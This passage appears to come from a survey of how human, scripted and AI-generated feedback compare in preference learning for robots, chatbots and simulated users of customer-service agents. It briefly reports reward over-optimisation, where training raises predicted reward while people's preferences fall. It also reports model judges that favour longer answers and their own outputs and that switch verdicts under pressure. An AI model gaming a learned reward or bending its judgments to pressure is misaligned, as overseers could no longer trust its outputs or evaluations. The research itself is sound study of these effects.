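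A person's mistake on any one of the ten original labels can therefore spread to thousands of similar pairs. Given that risk, VOTP's average drop of about 3 points with human labels across seven datasets is a good result, and most of the drop came from one walker dataset.

The scripted results for sliding a plate and for sweeping an object into a hole are both 57.6%, which is probably a coincidence rather than a copying error. Their standard deviations differ (5.4 and 7.4), and the published average for the four robot-arm tasks is correct with both results at 57.6%. With five runs of 25 test attempts each, a success rate can only change in steps of 0.8 points, so two tasks can easily have the same rate.

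A more important limitation is that the comparison leaves out an eighth dataset, in which a partly trained hopper moves forward. The researchers used only human labels for that dataset because they found that scripted labels didn't work, even in large numbers. The average gap therefore excludes the dataset where, by their account, the script was least useful.

### When most labels contradict the task reward

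Another paper from 2026 reports that 60% of the human labels on one hand-manipulation dataset, and 55% on another, contradicted the task reward. Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce such rates. A person who shares the script's goal, guesses on 40% of the pairs and labels the rest correctly would get about 20% wrong. Guessing on every pair would raise that to about 50%. For the rate to stay above 50%, something must push the labels in the wrong direction.

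There are several possible causes:

- **Chance.** Kim and colleagues' public labels for a pen-twirling hand, which An and colleagues used, contain only 100 comparisons per dataset. With 100 labels, somebody who guesses every time will contradict the task reward on 60 or more about 3% of the time, and on 55 or more about 18% of the time. If the two hand-manipulation datasets are that small, chance could easily explain the 55%, though it is a less convincing explanation for the 60%.
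- **Ties.** If a person calls 20% of pairs equal and the script never does, a count that treats every tie as a contradiction begins at 20%. Guessing on the remaining 80% adds another 40 points, which brings the total to 60%.
- **Different aims.** A person may prefer a hand that holds the pen securely, while the task reward favours one that brings it closer to the target angle. People may also judge where a movement is leading, as the regret model predicts.
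- **A coding error.** If a program swaps the two clips when it saves the labels, 40% disagreement becomes 60%.

Researchers could distinguish these causes by checking some pairs by hand and asking a second person to label them. If the two labellers agree with each other but not with the task reward, the likely cause is a difference in aims. If they disagree with each other half the time, they are probably guessing.

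Human labels for the pen-twirling hand didn't obviously produce bad agents. In An and colleagues' tests, IQL scored 53.0 and 42.9 on two pen datasets with the Preference Transformer's reward model, and 53.8 and 51.3 with the task reward. These scores varied by 24 to 37 points between runs, so even a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed. The recordings also include human demonstrations, which an agent can partly imitate whatever the labels are.

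### Eight people who gave ratings

Ratings are another way to label recordings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, human and simulated ratings worked about equally well. The eight participants each gave 100 ratings per task, using between 4 and 12 rating classes, and reported a low workload.

Ratings can give the learner many comparisons for little effort. If a person sorts 100 clips into four equal classes, the ratings imply an order for 3,750 of the 4,950 possible pairs. With ten equal classes, they imply an order for 4,500. A misplaced clip puts some pairs in the wrong order, but a clip placed one class too high is still ordered correctly relative to most of the others. This may be one reason why inconsistent ratings did little harm.

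Eight people are too few to rule out a moderate gap, especially if some people rate much less consistently than others. The participants reported their own workload, and the job was fairly short. Their scores suggest that 100 ratings is a reasonable number to ask for, but not that people could rate for hours without getting tired.

### The results side by side

The table gives average scores, which aren't comparable between studies because the tasks differ. TD3BC is an offline algorithm that adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

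| Study and tasks | Sample | Learner | Script | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 4 hopper and walker datasets | Researchers' labels, 100–500 pairs per dataset, 8 runs | Standard model, IQL | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| | | Preference Transformer, IQL | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| An and colleagues, 6 datasets of moving robots | Researchers' labels, 100–500 pairs per dataset, 5 runs | Preference Transformer, CQL | Much lower than with people | 62.2 |
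| Yuan and colleagues, 9 datasets of moving robots | About 100 workers for the whole project, 3 runs | Standard model, IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| | | Standard model, TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| | | Transformer, TD3BC | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Breakout | 2,000 pairs, 3 runs | Image-based model, CQL | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 3 driving scenarios | 3 runs | IQL | 63% | 71% |
| VOTP, 7 datasets | 10 labelled pairs per dataset, 5 runs | VOTP, IQL | 78.6 | 75.5 |
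| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* | 8 people, 100 ratings per task | Rating-based | Small gap | Small gap |

### Whether the best algorithm depends on the teacher

In Yuan and colleagues' tests with TD3BC, switching from scripted to crowd labels changed which reward model scored higher. That matters more to someone choosing an algorithm than a gap in scores that leaves the ranking the same. The standard reward model beat the transformer by 11.5 points with scripted labels and lost to it by about 20 with crowd labels. The standard model did worse with crowd labels on all nine datasets, so the reversal wasn't caused by one unusual dataset.

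The script's labels may suit the standard model because both the script and the model count every step of a clip equally. People may react more strongly to a fall or a wrong turn, so a model that can give those moments more weight would have an advantage with their labels.

If this is right, the transformer should do better relative to the standard model whenever people replace the script. The papers by Kim and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues together report 12 pairs of averages that can test this, covering different groups of tasks and offline algorithms. In 10 of the 12, the transformer did better relative to the standard model with human labels than with scripted ones. Some of these changes are tiny, and the 12 tests aren't independent because several averages share the same recordings. Still, the pattern is better evidence than any single change in the ranking.

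By contrast, the change at the top of Kim and colleagues' ranking for the hopper and walker depends on one noisy dataset. The second model, which considers earlier events but has no weights, came first with scripted labels, and the Preference Transformer came first with human labels. Without one hopper dataset, on which both models' scores varied by about 30 points or more between runs, the Preference Transformer would have come first with both sets of labels.

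Which offline algorithm does better can also depend on the teacher. With the standard reward model, TD3BC was about a point ahead of IQL on scripted labels but 21 points behind on crowd labels. With the transformer reward model, IQL led by about 7 points on scripted labels, while TD3BC led by about 3 on crowd labels. With only three runs, the smaller leads could easily be due to chance.

Results for a single dataset can reverse between research groups. On the recordings of the partly trained hopper, Kim and colleagues' standard model did far worse with human labels than with scripted ones (11.6 against 62.8). With the same offline algorithm, Yuan and colleagues' standard model did better with human labels (87.1 against 70.1). The two groups' labellers, instructions and code all differed, so any of these could explain the reversal.

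Results can differ even when the human labels are the same. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer scored 84.5 on this dataset, but it averaged 59.7 when An and colleagues trained it on the published labels with the same offline algorithm. That difference of about 25 points is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

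## Language models: human annotators compared with model-generated feedback

Chatbots also learn from recorded comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the robot studies, and gives each whole response a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

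Language tasks usually have no task reward from which to script a teacher. A script can measure a simulated walker's speed, but nobody can write a function that measures how good a summary or a piece of advice is. Some tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, are exceptions, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats such checkable rewards separately. For other tasks, researchers who want cheap labels ask another language model to choose between responses. This model judge replaces the scripted teacher, but its choices don't come from a known reward function. Researchers therefore often ask people which trained model they prefer, and that measure doesn't favour the model judge the way a task reward favours a scripted teacher.

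### AlpacaFarm: a simulator that needed mistakes

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether researchers developing a training method would choose the same one using simulated labels as they would using paid human labels. They fine-tuned a small language model, LLaMA 7B, on 10,000 written examples and collected comparisons of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowd workers made these comparisons for about $3,000. Thirteen simulated annotators, built from commercial language models with different prompts, made them for about a fiftieth of that cost.

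The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and measured how often the models' responses beat those of an older OpenAI model. People judged the models trained on human labels, and the simulated annotators judged the others. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the ranking includes ready-made systems such as GPT-4 and two models that learned only from written examples. Only four methods learned from preference labels and went through both procedures:

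| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Write 1,024 responses and keep the highest-scoring one | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tune on such winning responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tune on the responses annotators preferred | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is reasonable evidence that the simulator can rank methods, at least for the simple, single-turn instructions in the test.

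Dubois and colleagues had to make their simulator of human feedback less accurate to get realistic results. Their first version used a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%). But it failed to reproduce over-optimisation, in which further training raises the predicted reward while people begin to like the responses less. Quality rose and then fell with human labels, but kept rising with GPT-4's. Choosing the best of 1,024 responses also looked much better than PPO with GPT-4's labels, whereas PPO did better with human labels.

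People's labels vary more than GPT-4's. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The final simulator used all 13 simulated annotators and reversed 25% of their labels at random, which raised its disagreement rate to 43%. Reversing a quarter of a judge's labels also lowers its agreement with people, for example from 65% of pairs to about 58%, but the noisier judge was still the better substitute for people when testing methods.

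The likely reason is that wrong labels cause the reward model to overrate some responses, and strong optimisation selects them. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one response in 200. A sample of four responses has about a 2% chance of including an overrated one, and a sample of 1,024 has a more than 99% chance.

Training on the noisy simulator's labels worked poorly, however. In comparisons judged by people, PPO models won 55% of the time when trained on human labels, 50% when trained on GPT-4's labels and 43% when trained on the noisy simulator's, while the starting model won 44%. The 5-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels is about twice its standard error with 805 test instructions, and it compares only one trained model of each kind.

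### Training on AI labels and on human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model-generated labels on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from public datasets. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, labelled the same pairs of responses. Because model judges can favour a response for its position, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two answers. They then trained a smaller model on each set of labels and asked people to judge the results.

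| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Neither rate differed significantly from an even split. The model trained on AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

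The judge's agreement with the human labels was more modest, reaching 78% on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness with the best prompts. The paper compares the 78% with an agreement rate of 73% to 77% between people. But for summaries, the researchers measured the judge only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which are probably easier.

Label disagreement again predicted the score gap poorly. A much smaller judge agreed with people on only 63% of the summary pairs, but the model trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the larger judge's labels (p = 0.07). On harmlessness, the AI labels contradicted more than a quarter of the human labels, yet people rated the model trained on the AI labels safer than the one trained on human labels. Agreement matters to some extent, since in a separate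 test of two models, the one trained on labels that agreed more with people's won significantly more often.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer results suggest that the gap depends on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) used direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to the labels without a separate reward model. On Reddit summaries, the trained model beat its starting model 60.2% of the time with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the figures were 55.7% and 49.2%, so GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement.

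The 2023 comparison had found no such loss on dialogue. The judge, the trained model and the training method all differed, so the two results can't show what caused the difference. Summaries may be easier to judge because people and models can check them against the original post, whereas the best reply in a conversation depends more on what the reader wants.

A model judge's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared asking a model to choose between two responses with asking it to score each one separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human harmlessness labels 60% of the time when choosing and 82% when scoring. On summaries, its agreement rose from 73% to 79%. A large gap between human and model judgments may therefore result from a poor prompt.

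People also call more ties. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and four model judges compared a trained model with its base model:

| Verdict | Majority of model judges | Majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model better | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Tie | 23.3% | 40.6% |
| Base model better | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of comparisons according to the model judges and 85% according to people. The model judges and people disagreed mainly about whether a pair was a tie. The people were non-experts and the sample was small, but a judge that rarely calls ties may have the same drawback in training as B-Pref's perfect scripted teacher, which never calls them.

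### Annotators who defended a choice they hadn't made

All these comparisons treat human labels as the standard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences behind those labels by adapting a choice-blindness experiment, in which researchers secretly swap what someone has chosen and then ask for reasons. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's dataset. After half of their choices, they saw one response on a new page, with a statement that they had selected it as the better one and a question asking why. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

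Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer a planet instead, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that people adopted the opposite preference 91% of the time. In 42 cases (21%), their reasons drew on the swapped response, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 cases (34.5%), their reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they may have written from memory without reading the page closely. In another 71, the reasons were too vague to trace to either response. The page also didn't show a second response to compare with the first. Wu used language models to classify the answers, although he checked the sorting of reasons by hand.

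The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their choices is a weak check on whether they meant them. It also did not change the stored labels, so it does not measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. Participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is better evidence on that question. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between the dataset's annotators and its researchers. Such unreliable labels may help explain why AI labels produced a more harmless model than human labels did in a 2023 experiment, which took its human labels for harmlessness from the same source.

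### How many swapped labels a reward model absorbs

Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from this dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of them. He measured accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks as the human label does, and margin, the average difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping about 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

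Wu argues that the usual accuracy check therefore hides serious damage. But a smaller margin is partly what a sound reward model should learn from unreliable labels. If annotators prefer one response with probability p and a fraction s of the labels is swapped, the labels favour that response with probability

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If the scores of two responses differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability p of 0.73 that the better one is preferred. Swapping 30% of the labels lowers this to 0.59, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.37, but the model still ranks the better response first.

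In practice, when 30% of the labels were swapped, the smaller model ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so about 8% of the test pairs must have gone from incorrectly to correctly ranked.

Wu tested whether swapping labels led to worse responses by having reward models choose the best of up to 64 candidates. The benefit of choosing shrank as he swapped more labels and disappeared at 50%, when the labels contain no information. However, he graded the chosen responses with the reward model trained on the original labels, which favours models trained on those labels.

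Which labels he swapped mattered more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Annotators are probably also least sure about small-margin pairs, so random swaps may understate the harm from real mistakes.

### Do similar prompts deserve equal scores?

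In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot responses during conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that annotators in these datasets who often scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart, on a scale of about 100, may lack firm preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores.

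By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain because 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent in a robustness check that used the same thresholds, apparently on a wider pool of pairs.

Many of these differences may be justified. People in PRISM were scoring responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same response twice. In 44 of those 65, both copies also came from the same model. Even an identical response could be more or less helpful at different points in a conversation.

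But some cases are hard to excuse, such as one person scoring the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Scores in the 44 strictest cases differed by 35 points on average. The researchers examined only inconsistent pairs, so these cases can't show how often people give identical responses the same score.

PluriHarms has a different problem, because its 36% figure counts some differences as inconsistent even though the researchers expected them. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of those pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps. The researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful, and people did so by an average of 23 points, a large enough difference to count as inconsistent. Nearly half of the differences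 above 15 points were in the expected direction under the definitions in the paper's appendix, which fit the paper's counts better than the definitions in the main text.

The other three pairs are a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the prompts in each pair equivalent, but people's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. In one of these pairs, about a nuclear reactor, the first prompt asked how to increase reactivity quickly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asked how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first scored 15 points higher on average. People may have reacted to the wording or thought the first request sounded more like sabotage.

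### Steady judges and biased judges

Model judges are only moderately consistent, so they don't fully solve the problem of inconsistent human annotators. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a calibrated judge labelled 382 pairs twice and gave consistent verdicts on 307 (80%).

Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs each, calmly telling each model that it had chosen the response it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the others between 4% and 33%. But the models could check the claim because their earlier answers were still visible to them. When those answers contained the choice without reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 52%.

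Pressure changed models' choices much more often than false information did. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Labelling systems don't normally challenge a judge's choice, so this result is weak evidence about errors in ordinary AI labels. But it suggests that a judge's verdict is unreliable if a developer's opinion gets into the prompt. The models included GPT-4o-mini and other older systems, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

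A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about what people want. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but model judges also favoured longer answers and their own outputs. Such judges could do little better than chance at recognising harm in responses to deliberate attempts to provoke it.

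*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between a model judge's probability of preferring a response and a person's probability of preferring it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but a model judge chooses the longer one 90% of the time. The judge is more consistent than the people, but its labels match the majority's preference only 10% of the time, and collecting more of them reinforces the mistake, as with teachers who accept every near miss. With 100 independent human labels, the majority would favour the shorter answer about 97% of the time.

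A small number of human labels may correct much of this bias. In *RLTHF*, people labelled a targeted 6% to 7% of the pairs, and a reward model refined with those labels relabelled the whole dataset. The resulting language model did better than one trained on human labels alone. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs worked less well. This may explain why Lee, Phatale and colleagues found in 2023 that simply combining human and model-generated feedback was no better than using human labels alone.

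## Simulated users of AI agents tested against 451 people

A model judge compares finished responses, but many AI agents work through conversation, so testing them requires a conversation partner. Developers often use a simulated user, a language model prompted or trained to play the customer. Its messages steer the conversation, and it can also rate the agent afterwards. It may differ from a person in both roles.

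### A customer, an agent and a rule

The benchmark tau-bench, published in 2024, tests agents that handle customer service for a shop and an airline. A simulated customer receives a written goal, such as changing a flight, and some personal details. The agent can't see these instructions, but it has the conversation, the company's policies, and tools for searching and changing a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a reward of 1 if the database ends in exactly the expected state and the agent's messages contain all the required information, and 0 otherwise.

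Suppose a customer, Ana, asks an agent to return her kettle and put the refund on her gift card. The agent asks for her order number. She doesn't have it, so she gives her name and postcode. The agent asks for the order number again, then lists her last nine orders and tells her to pick one. She finds the kettle and confirms the return, and the agent makes her confirm it twice more before telling her the refund is on its way. The database now records the right item and gift card, so the reward is 1. Ana would probably call the agent inefficient and avoid it next time.

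### The same tasks with people as customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the tau-bench protocol with people in the customer's role. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour.

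The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. That 14-point difference is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for 495 conversations is roughly 4 points either way. The agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex role instructions, not to greater realism.

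People wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its turns, and people in about 15%. A person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked for details, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished the same task in three. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an alternative.

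Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators give agents an "easy mode". This is plausible, because a customer who volunteers every detail leaves the agent less to find out. But they didn't vary the simulators' behaviours one at a time, so the study can't show which behaviours raise the success rate.

The human data has limitations too. Participants were playing a role, and someone who had really lost money might be less patient. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out poor-quality conversations. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. It was also told to check that survey answers looked human, so it may have removed some people who write like a language model, which would make the measured gap slightly too large.

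Short human replies don't always hurt an agent's performance. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that finds and handles objects, and asks the user when a request is unclear. The agent succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a real user and 29 with a simulated one, although the person's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's 30.2. With so few tasks, a 10-point difference in success rate could easily go undetected.

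### How the User-Sim Index is built

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour:

- D1 covers communication style, such as message length and politeness.
- D2 covers how much information the customer gives and how early.
- D3 covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- D4 covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

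Each score averages several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the simulator gets

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's 1% of short messages against people's 29% gives 6.7, and its 49% of polite turns against 15.3% gives 47.6. Equal values give 100.

The fifth score compares task outcomes. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. They call the result the expected calibration error, or ECE. The sixth score, Eval, is 100 minus the average difference between the model's ratings and people's, as a percentage of the rating scale. The index is then

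(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0. Its scores ranged from 45.1 for communication style to 88.1 for outcomes. Comparing one group of participants with another gave 92.7, so variation among people explains only a small part of the gap.

The index depends on ratios, so a rare habit can count as much as a common one. In one set of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their turns, and a simulator that never did so would score 0 on that measure. The word lists behind D4 also don't show whether an angry message followed a mistake by the agent.

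The separate scores are often more useful than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as the ECE between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3. Matching people's success rates is therefore weak evidence that a simulator behaves like them.

### Generous ratings and a rule that misses the point

After each conversation, participants rated the agent on efficiency, human-likeness, whether they would use it again and several other measures. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

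The rule that sets the reward also agreed poorly with people. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. They were thus at least as likely to report success when the reward was 0 as when it was 1. Correct refusals may account for some of the disagreement. The reward was usually 1 when participants said that company policy had blocked their request and that the agent had explained this.

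On all eight survey questions, people gave almost the same ratings to conversations that passed and those that failed, so the reward is a poor substitute for asking users what they thought. Either the people or the reward can be wrong about whether the agent did its job. A customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent refunded the wrong card, and tau-bench has known errors in its tasks and rewards.

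### Better models are not always better customers

A more capable model might be expected to imitate people better. Among OpenAI's models this was roughly true, but not among Google's or Anthropic's:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo: 62.1 | GPT-4o: 71.2 | GPT-5.1: 73.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 61.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |
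| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 60.3 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |

One likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant makes an unusually cooperative customer.

Newer models may have the same problem. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with three frontier models as customers, compared with 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the difference comes from a stronger agent.

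Prompting a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, its polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

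### Which people a simulator resembles

A simulator can also match some users better than others. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of tau-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so its average success rate with the simulator was 50%.

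The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, but its success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's overall success rate nearly matched the first group's rate and was more than 10 points higher than the second's.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users understate success on the hardest tasks. The agent had failed these every time with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference probably comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent that can solve a task one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so it would probably do better on a retest with any customer.

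### Missing commands and invented thanks

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) looked at the whole range of users, not just averages. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A language model extracted each user's goal, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals with a different assistant. Another model described each user's behavior, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 types.

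If P is the share of real users in a cluster and Q the share of simulated ones, the measure of missed behaviour is

Σ P log(P / Q), summing over all clusters.

If 30% of real users give terse commands but only 3% of simulated users do, that cluster adds 0.3 × log(10), or about 0.69, to the total. Swapping P and Q gives the measure of invented behaviour, which is large when simulators often do something that people rarely do.

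Mehri and colleagues also report a combined measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing.

For coding, the researchers examined which behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, got right and wrong:

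- It reproduced requests for alternatives, rejections of proposed solutions and reports of errors.
- It missed terse messages, businesslike exchanges and blunt commands.
- It invented enthusiasm, frequent thanks, greetings and farewells.

Other data suggest that real users seldom give praise. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had a language model classify users' reactions in 238,636 turns from WildChat, and it found criticism in 14% and praise in 1.3%. The people who taught robots in earlier studies mostly gave praise, but giving feedback was their task. Chatbot users want something done and can move on when they get it.

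Some of the gap that Mehri and colleagues measured may come from a difference in assistants. WildChat's users talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model whose answers may have deserved more thanks. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't account for this difference. The ranking of simulators is less affected, since they all talked to the same assistant.

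The ranking also depends on the task. HumanLM-opinion, a small model fine-tuned to simulate people, was among the best simulators for coding in this study but had the lowest index of all 31 simulators in the tau-bench study. Following a customer's detailed instructions and imitating a programmer's habits seem to be different skills.

Choosing at random between two simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for each coding conversation reduced the divergence slightly, from 0.246 for the better of the two to 0.226.

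### Testing an agent and training one

A simulator's errors can distort an agent's scores in testing, but in training they can change the agent itself. Suppose simulated customers always give their order number in the first message. Testing with them inflates scores and hides the difference between an agent that asks for missing details and one that guesses. An agent trained with them gains nothing by asking for the number, so it may never learn to ask.

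Over-positive ratings can be worse for testing than for training. If a simulator adds one point to every rating, a test overstates how satisfied users are, but training that compares an agent's attempts with one another is unaffected because the extra point cancels out. Training does suffer if the simulator adds the point only for certain behaviour, such as long replies, because the agent will then learn to write them.

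In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested with people how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's training. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had written in WildChat. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversations to provide the reward.

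The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. The participants chose the better reply at each of at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants:

| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the role-playing simulator | Original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
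| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator | Original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator | Trained on the role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The more faithful simulator therefore produced a better assistant, which people preferred about four times in seven. Training on the role-playing simulator brought no measurable benefit, although the assistant's score from the model judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that simulator. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it hasn't trained on can thus reveal a problem before any people take part.

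The intervals reflect variation among participants but not among training runs, because Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator. Of the assistants trained on role-playing simulators, people tested only the one trained on the simplest version. On WildBench, which uses language models to score responses to real user requests, an assistant trained on a role-playing simulator with real opening messages and varied personalities beat the original assistant 61.3% of the time. The rate was 55.4% with the simplest version and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. In tests with people, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage might therefore be smaller over a well-designed role-playing simulator. WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulator, since the benchmark's requests also come from WildChat.

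On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's lead was largest in creative writing. It was not significant in maths or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer than on adapting to the user.

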